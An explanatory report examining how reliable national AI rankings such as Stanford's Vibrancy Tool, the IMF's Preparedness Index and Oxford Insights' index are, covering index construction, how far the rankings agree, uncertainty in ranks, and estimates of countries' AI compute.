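# How reliable are rankings of national AI capability, given how unevenly countries grow?

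## What do rankings of national AI capability measure?

Rankings of national AI capability compare countries by how much artificial intelligence (AI) they develop, how widely they use it, or how well placed they are to use it. Nearly all are composite indexes, which rescale several indicators, weight them and add them up into a single score. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, traces the genre to 2017, when the computer scientist Yoav Shoham called for factual tracking of AI and Stanford University published its first AI Index report. Universities, consultancies, news companies and international bodies have since made their own, and officials and journalists quote them when discussing which countries are ahead.

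A country's place can differ a great deal between rankings. China ranks second on the 2025 edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, with 36.95 points to 78.60 for the United States, as Outlook Business reported in *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. But China ranked 31st, with a score of 0.63, on the AI Preparedness Index that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) released in June 2024, which runs from 0 to 1, according to IndiaAI in *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. The gap is wider for India, which ranked third on Stanford's tool and 72nd on the IMF's index.

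Both placings of China can be right because Stanford and the IMF measured different things. Stanford mostly counts AI activity, such as research papers, patents, notable models and private investment. Many of these are national totals, which are large for a country with 1.4 billion people and a large research sector. The IMF measures the conditions for adopting AI, such as broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, science graduates as a share of all graduates, tariff rates, the free movement of capital and the quality of the law. Nearly all of these are per-person figures, shares or ratings, so a country gains almost nothing from being large. The IMF explains in its note on the *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* that the index measures preparedness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it. It also asks readers not to use the index for ranking, but most press coverage has ignored this request.

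### Capability, readiness and leadership

National AI capability means what the organisations in a country can now build and run with AI: their models, chips, data centres, skilled people and working applications. AI readiness means how well placed a country's government, firms and workers are to adopt AI, whether or not they build it. Denmark scores 0.78 on the IMF's AI readiness index, slightly above the United States at 0.77, though it builds few of the leading models. This is possible because the index measures readiness rather than capability.

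AI leadership means being ahead of other countries on a stated measure at a stated date, so the term means little without the measure. In 2025, China and the United States each led on a different measure. Chinese firms shipped 88.7 percent of the world's humanoid robots, while the United States received more than 80 percent of venture investment in computing infrastructure, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily* (刘 2026).

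Rankings can also differ in whether they measure level, share or growth rate. A country's level is how much of something it has, its share is its portion of the world total, and its growth rate is how fast the amount is changing. Take compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so that they can add up different kinds of chips, though these conversions may be inaccurate. Suppose a country has 400,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of one million, a 40 percent share. Over the next year, the country's compute grows by 50 percent to 600,000, while the world total doubles to two million. Its level has risen, but its share has fallen to 30 percent. A newspaper could accurately report the country's level, share or growth rate, and readers would get a different impression from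 each.

In the 2026 edition of China's own Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China produces with Peking University, the United States scored 78.44 and China 60.49, a clear American lead. But the gap was 22.02 points on the data for 2023, 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025, so China was closing it by about two points a year. At that rate, the gap would vanish around 2034. This extrapolation assumes that the recent rate continues, which the scores alone give no reason to believe. The total also hides movements in opposite directions. 刘 reports that China narrowed the gap by more than ten points on several indicators, including data centres and high-impact machine-learning models, but fell further behind in AI venture investment.

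### Building a composite index

The arithmetic behind these scores is simple enough to do by hand. An index of three invented countries, Arden, Belmar and Corvia, might use three indicators: the number of notable AI models each country released last year, its compute, and the share of its firms that use AI. Choosing these indicators and leaving out others, such as patents or schooling, is the most important decision in making the index, and it comes before any arithmetic.

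The indicators come in different units, and nobody can add models to percentages. So the makers rescale. The IMF's method, a common one, takes a country's value, subtracts the lowest value of any country in the sample, and divides by the distance between the highest and the lowest:

rescaled value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The best country on each indicator gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in between. Belmar has 400,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest country has 100,000 and the highest has 500,000, so Belmar gets (400,000 − 100,000) / (500,000 − 100,000), or 0.75. The table gives each raw figure with its rescaled value after the arrow.

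| Country | Notable models | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | Firms using AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 50 → 1.00 | 500 → 1.00 | 20 → 0.00 |
| Belmar | 30 → 0.50 | 400 → 0.75 | 40 → 0.50 |
| Corvia | 10 → 0.00 | 100 → 0.00 | 60 → 1.00 |

The ranking's makers then choose a weight for each indicator, multiply each country's indicator scores by those weights, and add up the results. With equal weights of one third, Arden scores 0.67, Belmar 0.58 and Corvia 0.33, so Arden ranks first. The makers could instead give more weight to firms' use of AI and split the remainder equally between the other two indicators.

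| Weight on firms' use of AI | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.33 | Arden |
| One half | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Belmar |
| Three fifths | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Corvia |

Each country comes first under some defensible weighting of the same data. Someone who cares about building AI will prefer the weighting in the first row, and someone who cares about AI's effect on ordinary businesses may prefer the one in the last.

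Rescaling sets zero at the bottom of the sample, so Corvia scores zero for compute although it owns 100,000 H100-equivalents. For the same reason, China's 36.95 and America's 78.60 at Stanford don't mean that China has 47 percent of American capability. Scores also depend on which other countries are in the sample. Suppose firms' use has a weight of 40 percent and the other two measures have 30 percent each. Arden then leads Belmar by 0.60 to 0.575. Now suppose a fourth country, Doria, joins the sample with 900,000 H100-equivalents, matching Corvia on models and Arden on firms' use. The top of the compute scale moves up, Arden's compute value drops from 1.00 to 0.50, and Belmar leads Arden by 0.4625 to 0.45, although neither country has changed. Similarly, a country whose compute doubles over time will lose points if the leader's compute triples.

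Published indexes set their weights in different ways. Stanford's team consulted a panel of experts to set default weights. Users can replace these with their own and choose between absolute and per-head versions of the ranking (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). Tortoise Media, the news company that started the Global AI Index, used fixed weights. The IMF gives equal weight to four broad dimensions, and to every indicator within each dimension.

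Weighting categories equally is not neutral, because an indicator's weight then depends on how many others share its category. The IMF lists ten indicators under digital infrastructure and only two under regulation and ethics. If each line of that list counts once, the number of landlines per 100 inhabitants makes up 2.5 percent of the final score, and a survey question about how well the law adapts to digital business makes up 12.5 percent. The one indicator that directly concerns AI research, a United Nations measure of activity in frontier technology, makes up about 4 percent. Surveys of people's perceptions supply roughly 45 percent of the total. The IMF's economists checked their weighting with principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives weights from the way indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. That gives some support to the weights, but it doesn't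 test whether landlines belong in the index.

Index makers must also decide how to handle missing data. The IMF gives an economy no overall score if fewer than a quarter of the figures for any one dimension are available, so in December 2024 it withdrew Taiwan's score, though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Other index makers estimate the missing figures.

### What the main rankings count

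Stanford's tool and the Global AI Index come closest to measuring capability. Fattorini and colleagues define "vibrancy" as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country, and they prefer data specific to AI over general figures such as total research spending. Some of their indicators are still indirect. The 2024 edition measured responsible AI by counting papers submitted to conferences, and public opinion partly by counting social media posts. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. The scoring now uses 23, down from 42, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, and a new Talent pillar merges education, workforce and diversity.

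India climbed from seventh to third in that same edition. AI Spectrum India attributes the rise to the country's growing pool of skilled people and its firms' adoption of AI, and notes that the new Talent pillar closely matches India's strengths. The rise may therefore reflect both changes in India and the new scoring, and the ranks alone don't show how much each contributed. Below the United States and China, scores are so close that small differences decide most of the order. South Korea, for example, scored 17.24 and the United Kingdom 16.64.

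Tortoise Media's Global AI Index is broader and less focused. Its 2024 edition scored 83 countries on 122 indicators, grouped under implementation, innovation and investment. Puerta Pereira lists as a limitation that many of these indicators have nothing to do with AI. Investment is difficult to include in any of these indexes because it reflects one year's spending and can swing sharply. For example, the United Kingdom's score for AI venture investment on the Chinese index rose nearly 35 points in 2025.

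The Government AI Readiness Index, made by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, measures readiness as the IMF's index does, but for governments. Earlier editions asked how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and rebuilt the index around 69 indicators in six pillars. China rose from 23rd to eighth. They attribute the rise to a growing body of evidence about China, and they think eighth is still too low because outsiders cannot easily see what the Chinese government is doing or how widely it has deployed AI. A low score can therefore reflect what outsiders cannot find out, and readers cannot tell when it does.

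The OECD.AI Index chiefly measures policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published it in February 2026 to track how far governments have carried out the OECD's 2019 recommendation on trustworthy AI. The index uses 28 AI-specific indicators in five policy areas, including investment in research, preparation for changes in the labour market and international co-operation (OECD, 2026). The OECD first planned, in its *AI Index* proposal, to cover as many countries as possible, but the published index covers only members, so China and India have no score.

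The AGILE Index, from a group of research institutes in Beijing, compares how well countries govern AI. In 2025 it ranked China first and the United States second, reversing the previous year's order. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the United States' fall mainly to more lenient policy on AI legislation, such as the repeal of Executive Order 14110, a 2023 presidential order on AI safety. The fall did not reflect any weakening of American laboratories. Chinese public money paid for the research, but the index's subject explains China's first place better than its makers' nationality does, since the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information, which is also Chinese, ranks the United States first by a wide margin.

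| Ranking | Maker | What it mainly counts | Countries | Indicators | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | AI activity: research, models, investment, talent | 36 | 23 | November 2025, data to 2024 |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | Implementation, innovation, investment | 83 | 122 | 2024 |
| Global AI Innovation Index | Chinese state institute with Peking University | Research, resources, industry, co-operation | 46 | 41 | July 2026, data to 2025 |
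| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | Governments' ability to turn AI to public benefit | 195 | 69 | January 2026 |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | Conditions for adopting AI | 174 | 29 | Data as of 2023, revised December 2024 |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | Progress on the OECD's AI policy recommendations | OECD members | 28 | February 2026 |
| AGILE Index | Beijing research institutes | AI governance | 40 | 43 | July 2025, data to 2024 |

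The age of the data, shown in the last column, is often overlooked. In early December 2026, Stanford's tool showed figures for 2024, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) promised an update by the end of the year. The IMF's data are from 2023. The delay does little harm to an index of preparedness, because landlines and literacy change slowly, but counts of models or compute can change a lot in two years.

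### What a forecast would add

None of these organizations gives forecasting as the purpose of its index. Stanford's team says its index is for gauging progress, the OECD says its index is for monitoring, and the IMF says its index is for helping countries find areas to improve. Oxford Insights comes closest by describing its new method as "forward-looking", but it doesn't say what outcome its scores should predict or when to check.

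But calling a country ready for AI implies that it will adopt AI faster or better than an unready one, and that can be tested. Such a test measures predictive validity, which is how well a measure taken now forecasts a stated outcome later, compared with a simple rule such as "nothing changes". In its note, the IMF calls the four dimensions "likely relevant" to smooth adoption and concedes that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs in order to absorb AI. A World Bank article finds that the IMF's high scores are clustered in high-income countries, and Zeng and colleagues find that richer countries tend to score higher on the AGILE Index. If a readiness index mostly tracks income, GDP per head might forecast adoption about as well, with much less work.

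The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in May after four senators asked it for a method of comparing the United States with other nations. GAO calls a country competitive if it performs as well as or better than others toward a specified outcome, which may be economic, societal or strategic. It separates developing AI from deploying it, and holds that a nation can compete without doing both. Analysts first choose the outcome, then pick indicators relevant to it, analyse the data and draw up policy options. In GAO's worked example, the outcome is the ability to influence global technical standards for AI.

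In the second step, GAO sorts indicators into drivers, which are actions or conditions that cause or enable the outcome, and signals, which show progress toward it. If the question is which country's firms will sell the most AI services abroad in 2030, compute and skilled engineers are drivers, and this year's export sales are a signal. The existing indexes add the two kinds together. A composite index could therefore give the same score to a country that has strong sales but has stopped investing and to one that has weak sales but is building data centres quickly, although their prospects are nearly opposite. GAO similarly says that competitiveness depends both on the capabilities a nation has now and on its ability to sustain and improve them over time.

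Choosing an outcome first also gives analysts a basis for setting the weights. In the example of Arden, Belmar and Corvia, no weighting was better than another because the index had no stated purpose. Once the analysts choose exports in 2030 as the outcome, they can study what has driven exports in similar industries and weight the factors accordingly. GAO instead surveyed experts on which factors matter most, much as Stanford consulted a panel about its weights. GAO's four steps also don't include checking whether an earlier assessment turned out to be right. A forecaster would need to add that step, writing down the outcome and date in advance and later checking whether the forecast was more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change.

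## Do the rankings agree with one another?

Rankings of national AI agree that the United States belongs at or near the top. They agree less about which country comes next, and hardly at all about some countries. In *Are we ready for AI?*, Levy Yeyati (2025) tried to measure how much the rankings differ.

He began with the indexes from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford and Tortoise Media, and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital technology in general and is separate from the OECD.AI Index. He then added the AGILE Index from Beijing and the Global Index on Responsible AI, which tracks what governments do to protect human rights as AI spreads. For each pair of indexes he calculated the Pearson correlation between their scores, which is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when high scores on one index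 tend to go with low scores on the other.

The average was 0.47 for the first five indexes and 0.33 for all seven. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the peer-reviewed version from the Inter-American Development Bank, gives the same averages. The figures for individual pairs of indexes vary greatly.

| Pair of indexes | Correlation | Chance of putting two countries in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
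| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 | 76% |
| AGILE and Oxford Insights | 0.50 | 67% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 | 52% |
| Stanford and Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 | 35% |

The last column uses the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π to convert each correlation, r, into the chance that both indexes put two randomly chosen countries in the same order. The formula assumes bell-shaped scores, so the percentages are approximate.

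Levy Yeyati writes his correlations as percentages and concludes that the rankings often disagree as much as they agree. But a correlation of 0.47 means that two indexes put a pair of countries in the same order about two times in three, not 47 percent of the time. Chance alone would give one in two. The agreement is better than his wording suggests, but still poor if both indexes are meant to measure the same thing.

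The gaps between a country's best and worst ranks look more dramatic.

| Country | Best rank | Worst rank | Gap in places | Gap as a share of the list (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 15th | 12 | 10 |
| China | 1st | 32nd | 31 | 21 |
| India | 4th | 65th | 61 | 74 |
| Estonia | 2nd | 32nd | 30 | 86 |

Raw ranks are misleading here because the lists run from 36 countries to more than 180. Estonia is 32nd on both Tortoise's index and Stanford's, which puts it in the top half of Tortoise's 83 countries but near the bottom of Stanford's 36. The last column therefore divides each rank by the length of its list before finding the gap. It leaves out the Going Digital Toolkit, which isn't an AI index. On this basis, the indexes disagree far more about Estonia than about China, and India's worst result is 34th of 40 on the AGILE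 Index rather than 65th on the IMF's much longer list.

Dividing a country's rank by the length of the list isn't a perfect fix, because Stanford's list leaves out most poorer countries, so the country in last place may still rank respectably worldwide. A country can also have two different ranks on the same index. Levy Yeyati gives India's rank on the IMF's index as 65th, while press reports of the June 2024 release gave it as 72nd. The IMF revised its data that December, which may explain the difference.

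### How much of the disagreement is real?

The rankings disagree partly because they have different purposes, which is why Stanford places China second and the IMF places it 31st. Puerta Pereira sorts AI indexes into two families, one concerned with development, adoption and preparedness and the other with governance, ethics and democratic values. The Global Index on Responsible AI belongs to the governance family and Stanford's tool mostly to the other. The two can therefore have a correlation of −0.44 without contradicting each other, since a country can train many models and do little to protect its citizens from them. An average correlation across these two indexes, Oxford Insights and the IMF has no clear meaning, and adding more governance indexes would probably lower it.

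How closely two rankings agree also depends on which countries are compared. Two readiness indexes can correlate strongly across the whole world just because both put countries like Denmark above countries like Chad, and still disagree about the order of Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose two indexes correlate at 0.93 across all countries, and we then look only at a group whose scores on one index are spread a third as widely. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation within that group is about 0.64. The 0.93 for Oxford Insights and the IMF comes from well over a hundred countries, and the 0.32 for the IMF and Stanford from at most 36, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Levy Yeyati himself advises caution in comparing coefficients from samples of different sizes.

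Extreme scores, by contrast, can inflate a correlation. Tortoise gives the United States 100, China 54 and the fourth-placed United Kingdom 30, and Stanford's scores drop in a similar way. Part of the 0.88 correlation between the two rankings may come from both placing the United States and China far ahead. A rank correlation, which Levy Yeyati did not calculate, would show how well they agree about the other countries.

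The study also contains two small errors. It counts 191 countries on the IMF's index, which lists 174. It also says that Stanford's tool leaves out Latin America, but Fattorini and colleagues include Brazil and Mexico. Neither error changes the broad pattern, but the second decimal place of any one correlation is not very reliable.

Levy Yeyati addresses the objection that the indexes measure different things by comparing only their sub-scores for innovation or research, which six of the seven include. The average correlation was still only 0.58, so the indexes appear to disagree even when they measure the same thing.

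However, sub-scores with similar names often measure different things. Tortoise's and Stanford's research scores correlate at 0.86, but Stanford's and the IMF's correlate at only 0.02. Stanford's covers research output, while the IMF's, called "innovation and economic integration", also reflects openness to trade. Stanford's 2024 education pillar, which consisted of two measures of AI degree programmes taught in English, also correlates at 0.02 with the IMF's pillar for human capital and labour market policies. On governance, Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.85, but Oxford Insights and AGILE's measure of the "governance environment" correlate at 0.02. The 0.58 is therefore weaker evidence of bad measurement than it first appears.

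Two clusters explain most of the pattern of agreement. Tortoise and Stanford chiefly measure AI activity, while Oxford Insights and the IMF measure readiness. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per head and whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean account for 43 percent of the variation in the IMF's scores and 39 percent in Oxford Insights', but only 3 percent in Stanford's. A reader interested in only activity or only readiness will find much more agreement than the headline average implies.

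Agreement between two indexes in the same cluster doesn't prove that either is right, because indexes that reuse the same data will share its errors. The IMF, for example, builds its index from data published by eight institutions, including the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, and other index makers can use the same sources.

### The same year, ranked three times

When different indexes disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a difference in purpose or an error in measurement. Stanford's tool allows a cleaner test because its makers have published three rankings of the same countries for 2023.

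In September 2024, Fattorini and colleagues ranked the United Kingdom third with 31.89 points, the United Arab Emirates fourth with 28.96 and India fifth with 28.16. A second version later that year used the same 42 indicators but put India fourth with 25.54 and the Emirates fifth with 22.72, while Japan replaced Belgium in the top ten. The 2025 edition, which cut the scoring to 23 indicators, put the United Kingdom sixth and India seventh for 2023, according to Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025). The September 2024 ranking also covered 2023, so the United Kingdom's place for that year fell from third to sixth.

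The weights may explain why Stanford's two 2024 versions differ. In September, four senior members of the team each assigned weights, and the median became the default. In the second version the team also gave less weight to indicators and pillars with patchy data. Stanford's figure for the American lead over China in 2023 fell from 34.4 points to 29.9 within a few months. China's own index, which uses a different scale, shows the gap closing by about two points a year, so a change in method can easily look like two years of catching up.

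The choice of edition also decides whether a country seems to be rising or falling. The 2025 edition ranks the United Kingdom fifth for 2024. That is a fall from third in the ranking for 2023 published a year earlier, but a climb from sixth in the 2025 edition's own ranking for 2023. India climbs one place in the first comparison and four in the second.

The changed places suggest that Stanford recalculated 2023 with the new indicators. If so, taking both years from one edition is fairer, and the new scoring cannot explain India's climb from seventh to third, because it applies to both years. It does explain why India started from seventh instead of fourth.

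Missing data add to the uncertainty. When a country has no figure for an indicator, Stanford's team uses the median of all the countries for that year, so a country that would have had a poor figure gets a middling one if it doesn't collect the data. The team normally requires 70 percent of the data, but it made exceptions for Estonia, Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey because of their strategic importance, and it advises caution about their results. Estonia's 32nd place, which greatly widened the gap between its rankings in different indexes, therefore depends partly on other countries' figures.

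An earlier edition seems to have avoided the problem by publishing no single ranking. Roger Swannell's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* reproduces what appears to be its introduction. In it, the makers call such rankings "notoriously tricky" and say that reducing varied measures to one number can be highly subjective. They thought it more responsible to let readers set the parameters. The later editions publish a default ranking, which newspapers report.

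### Why a rank needs an error margin

A small change in a country's score can leave its rank untouched or move it several places, depending on how close the neighbouring scores are. In the second version of Stanford's 2023 ranking, 30 points separated first place from second, and only nine separated third from tenth. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can significantly affect ranks in the middle and lower tiers, and that one unusual figure can distort a country's result for a year. They planned to add three- or five-year averages.

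Analysts can make this warning precise by calculating a confidence interval for each country's rank. They first decide how large a difference between two scores must be to count as reliable. A country's best plausible rank is one more than the number of countries reliably ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of countries ranked minus the number reliably behind it.

The gap between India and the United Arab Emirates changed by 3.6 points between the two versions of Stanford's 2024 scores, so it seems reasonable to treat differences of three points or less as unreliable. On that assumption, South Korea, officially seventh for 2023 with 20.48 points, could rank anywhere from fifth to tenth, or lower if countries outside the top ten are also close. Only the United States, China, the United Kingdom and India are reliably ahead of it, and Germany, Japan and Singapore, just below it, are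 all within three points. China stays second, 30 points behind the United States and 13 ahead of the United Kingdom.

The economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues developed a way to construct such intervals when scores come from samples, while limiting the false differences that arise from comparing many pairs. When they applied it to tests of schoolchildren in developed countries, conclusions about which countries did best and worst held up fairly well. Several well-known findings about which American neighbourhoods give children the best chances of moving up the income scale did not, because the errors there were larger relative to the gaps between scores.

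Most AI indexes don't fit this method neatly, because a count of patents isn't a random sample. Their uncertainty comes mainly from choices about indicators, weights and missing data. The equivalent is to recalculate the index thousands of times under different reasonable choices and report the range of ranks each country receives. Fattorini and colleagues suggested in September 2024 that a future version of the tool might let users test different ways of filling in missing data.

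Of the three invented countries in the explanation of composite indexes, Arden and Corvia each came first under one set of weights and last under another. Belmar never comes last, whatever the weights. Its score never drops below 0.5, and Arden's and Corvia's scores always add up to 1, so one of them must be at or below 0.5. A range of ranks would show that Belmar's place is more secure than either rival's, whereas a single table with equal weights would show only that it came second.

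### Ranking countries against expectations

Another approach is to ask whether a country does better than similar countries. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, a World Bank working paper, compared countries' scores on the IMF's index with the scores their economic complexity would predict. Economic complexity measures how much knowledge an economy contains, which researchers infer from how varied and sophisticated its exports are. Mandon combined an export-based measure with one based on research papers, then fitted a straight line relating the result to the IMF's scores, giving more populous countries more weight. A country counts as an "overperformer" if it scores above the line and above both the average and the median for its income group.

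Twenty-four countries qualified as overperformers, scoring higher than their economies would predict. Ten are rich, including Denmark, Japan and Singapore. Seven are upper-middle-income countries, including China, and the remaining seven include India, Ghana and Rwanda. The United States, third on the IMF's own list, did not qualify because its score is about what its economy would predict. India qualified despite ranking well down that list. The list of overperformers stayed the same when Mandon dropped the population weights.

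The meaning of the list is less clear. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon's article about the study, attributes scores above the line to deliberate policy. But the gap between a country's score and the line includes everything that economic complexity leaves out, along with errors in both measures. In his paper, Mandon tested 67 historical, political and economic variables as predictors of the IMF's scores. Among the most robust were life expectancy, education and the size of the economy in 1960, as well as being in East Asia, none of which today's governments chose.

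The choice of index could also matter. Mandon preferred the IMF's index to Oxford Insights' largely because he considers the IMF more accountable, and says others could repeat the exercise with another index. The two indices correlate at 0.93, but much of what they share is the predictable part that Mandon's method removes, so what remains could differ much more than the total scores do.

Mandon also finds that regulation and ethics is the strongest driver of overperformance in every income group, and he advises governments to work on governance before infrastructure. The IMF's pillar for regulation and ethics has only two indicators, both heavily weighted, so a better result on either moves a country a long way up the index. The advice may be sound on other grounds, but it would also suit a government that only wanted to raise its ranking.

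### Investing for the index

Levy Yeyati calls it "investing for the index" when governments spend on what raises their score instead of what their citizens need. His clearest example is Saudi Arabia, whose data and AI strategy includes a goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also says that the United Arab Emirates set up AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings, and that several Latin American countries have published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no money to carry them out.

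This evidence is thin. The Saudi target is a stated aim, but it doesn't show that the government diverted money from anything more useful. Levy Yeyati concedes that the Emirates had other reasons, and he describes the Latin American evidence as anecdotal. He doesn't compare what governments spent before and after a ranking appeared, a comparison that would settle the matter.

Governments do have opportunities to game the rankings, though, because some indicators are easy to raise. Among the 42 that Stanford used in 2024, one recorded only whether a country had a national AI strategy. Others counted AI laws passed, mentions of AI in parliament and posts about AI on social media. A government could improve on several of these within a year without anyone in the country building or using more AI. Supercomputers and notable models, which Stanford also counted, are much harder to increase. The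 risk of gaming is therefore greatest in indexes that give credit for strategies and laws without measuring their effects.

Levy Yeyati proposes an index that does not rank countries. Each country would choose the goals that matter to it, such as research, economic growth or social protection, set their weights in consultation with its citizens and firms, and measure its progress towards them. This would remove the incentive to overtake a neighbour, but it would also let a government choose goals that it has nearly reached. Levy Yeyati accepts that such scores could not be compared across countries, so he would keep a conventional composite index alongside them. Governments would still be tempted to invest in whatever raised their score on that index.

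## How accurately can a country's AI computing power be counted?

Chips are physical objects, but no public register of AI chips exists, so every national total of AI compute is an estimate. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 15 percent, depending on the method. Compute looks like the most solid indicator in any ranking because others, such as survey answers and national strategies, are matters of judgement.

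Counting data centres is the easiest method but the least useful. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany and 449 in China, and cautions that these counts ignore size and computing capacity. Analysts therefore count chips and convert them into H100-equivalents. A common conversion, used in the *AI Chip Sales* database from the research group Epoch AI, divides the peak number of operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

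### Clusters, sales and customs records

One way to estimate a country's AI computing power is to count its large clusters, which are groups of AI chips on a single campus. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched for them in company announcements, supercomputer lists and records of notable AI models. They included clusters that, when they started running, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading cluster, and found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025. In March 2025 the working American clusters had 850,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese ones 110,000 and those in the European Union 50,000. In May 2025 Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, put the American share of performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

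These shares cover only the clusters that researchers know about, which hold 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. The dataset includes about half of Meta's compute and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues caution that adding a single system can change the distribution significantly. In their data, China's share rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell to 15 percent, and they don't know whether the peak was real. They still consider the national shares broadly representative, because they could check them against other data.

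Another way is to combine chip designers' reported revenue with analysts' price estimates, which gives a rough number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns those chips to owners. Nvidia, the largest designer, discloses that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from a few very large customers, and analysts estimate how much each one buys. Epoch AI then compares these estimates with each company's total investment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's investment than before, which seemed unlikely during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

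By this method, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimates are approximate, with most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals for chip sales spanning a factor of about two. The data also record chips when the designer delivers them, often to a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass before a data centre switches them on.

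A third method uses customs records. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a tool that combines global customs data with data on domestic production, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. The tool estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. But customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in a report on a surge in shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia.

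| Method | Period | United States | China | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 80–90% of the world's capacity |
| Sales traced to owners | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies only) | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad |
| Customs and production data | Since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Who owns and uses the chips |

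The American figures are close partly by luck, because they measure different things. The 71 percent is the share of compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including their data centres abroad but excluding other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave. The 72 percent is the share located inside the United States, whoever owns it.

For China, the lowest figure leaves out smuggled chips, and the highest may partly reflect how performance was measured. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, with 8-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues calculated national shares from 16-bit performance, on which the American clusters lead the Chinese ones by about five to one. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit performance where a chip supports it, and on that measure the lead for the same clusters is nearly eight to one. The lead grows because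 an H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits, while the chips in the Chinese clusters evidently gain much less on average. The customs estimate implies a lead of about seven to one, so the two methods agree more closely than the figures of 15 and 10 percent suggest.

The date of a count also matters, because the world's stock of compute more than doubles in a year and older chips soon make up little of the total. Epoch AI says the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

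### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

Customs records show where a chip landed and sales data show which company bought it, but neither shows who uses it. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, keeps Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. These chips would count as Malaysia's by location, Singapore's by owner and China's by user. The ownership is also uncertain, because C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

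Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If they are right, a count of notable models would credit the models to China, while a count of computing power would credit the chips used to build them to Malaysia.

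ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything that Chinese companies can reach, wherever it is.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents (middle estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
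| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

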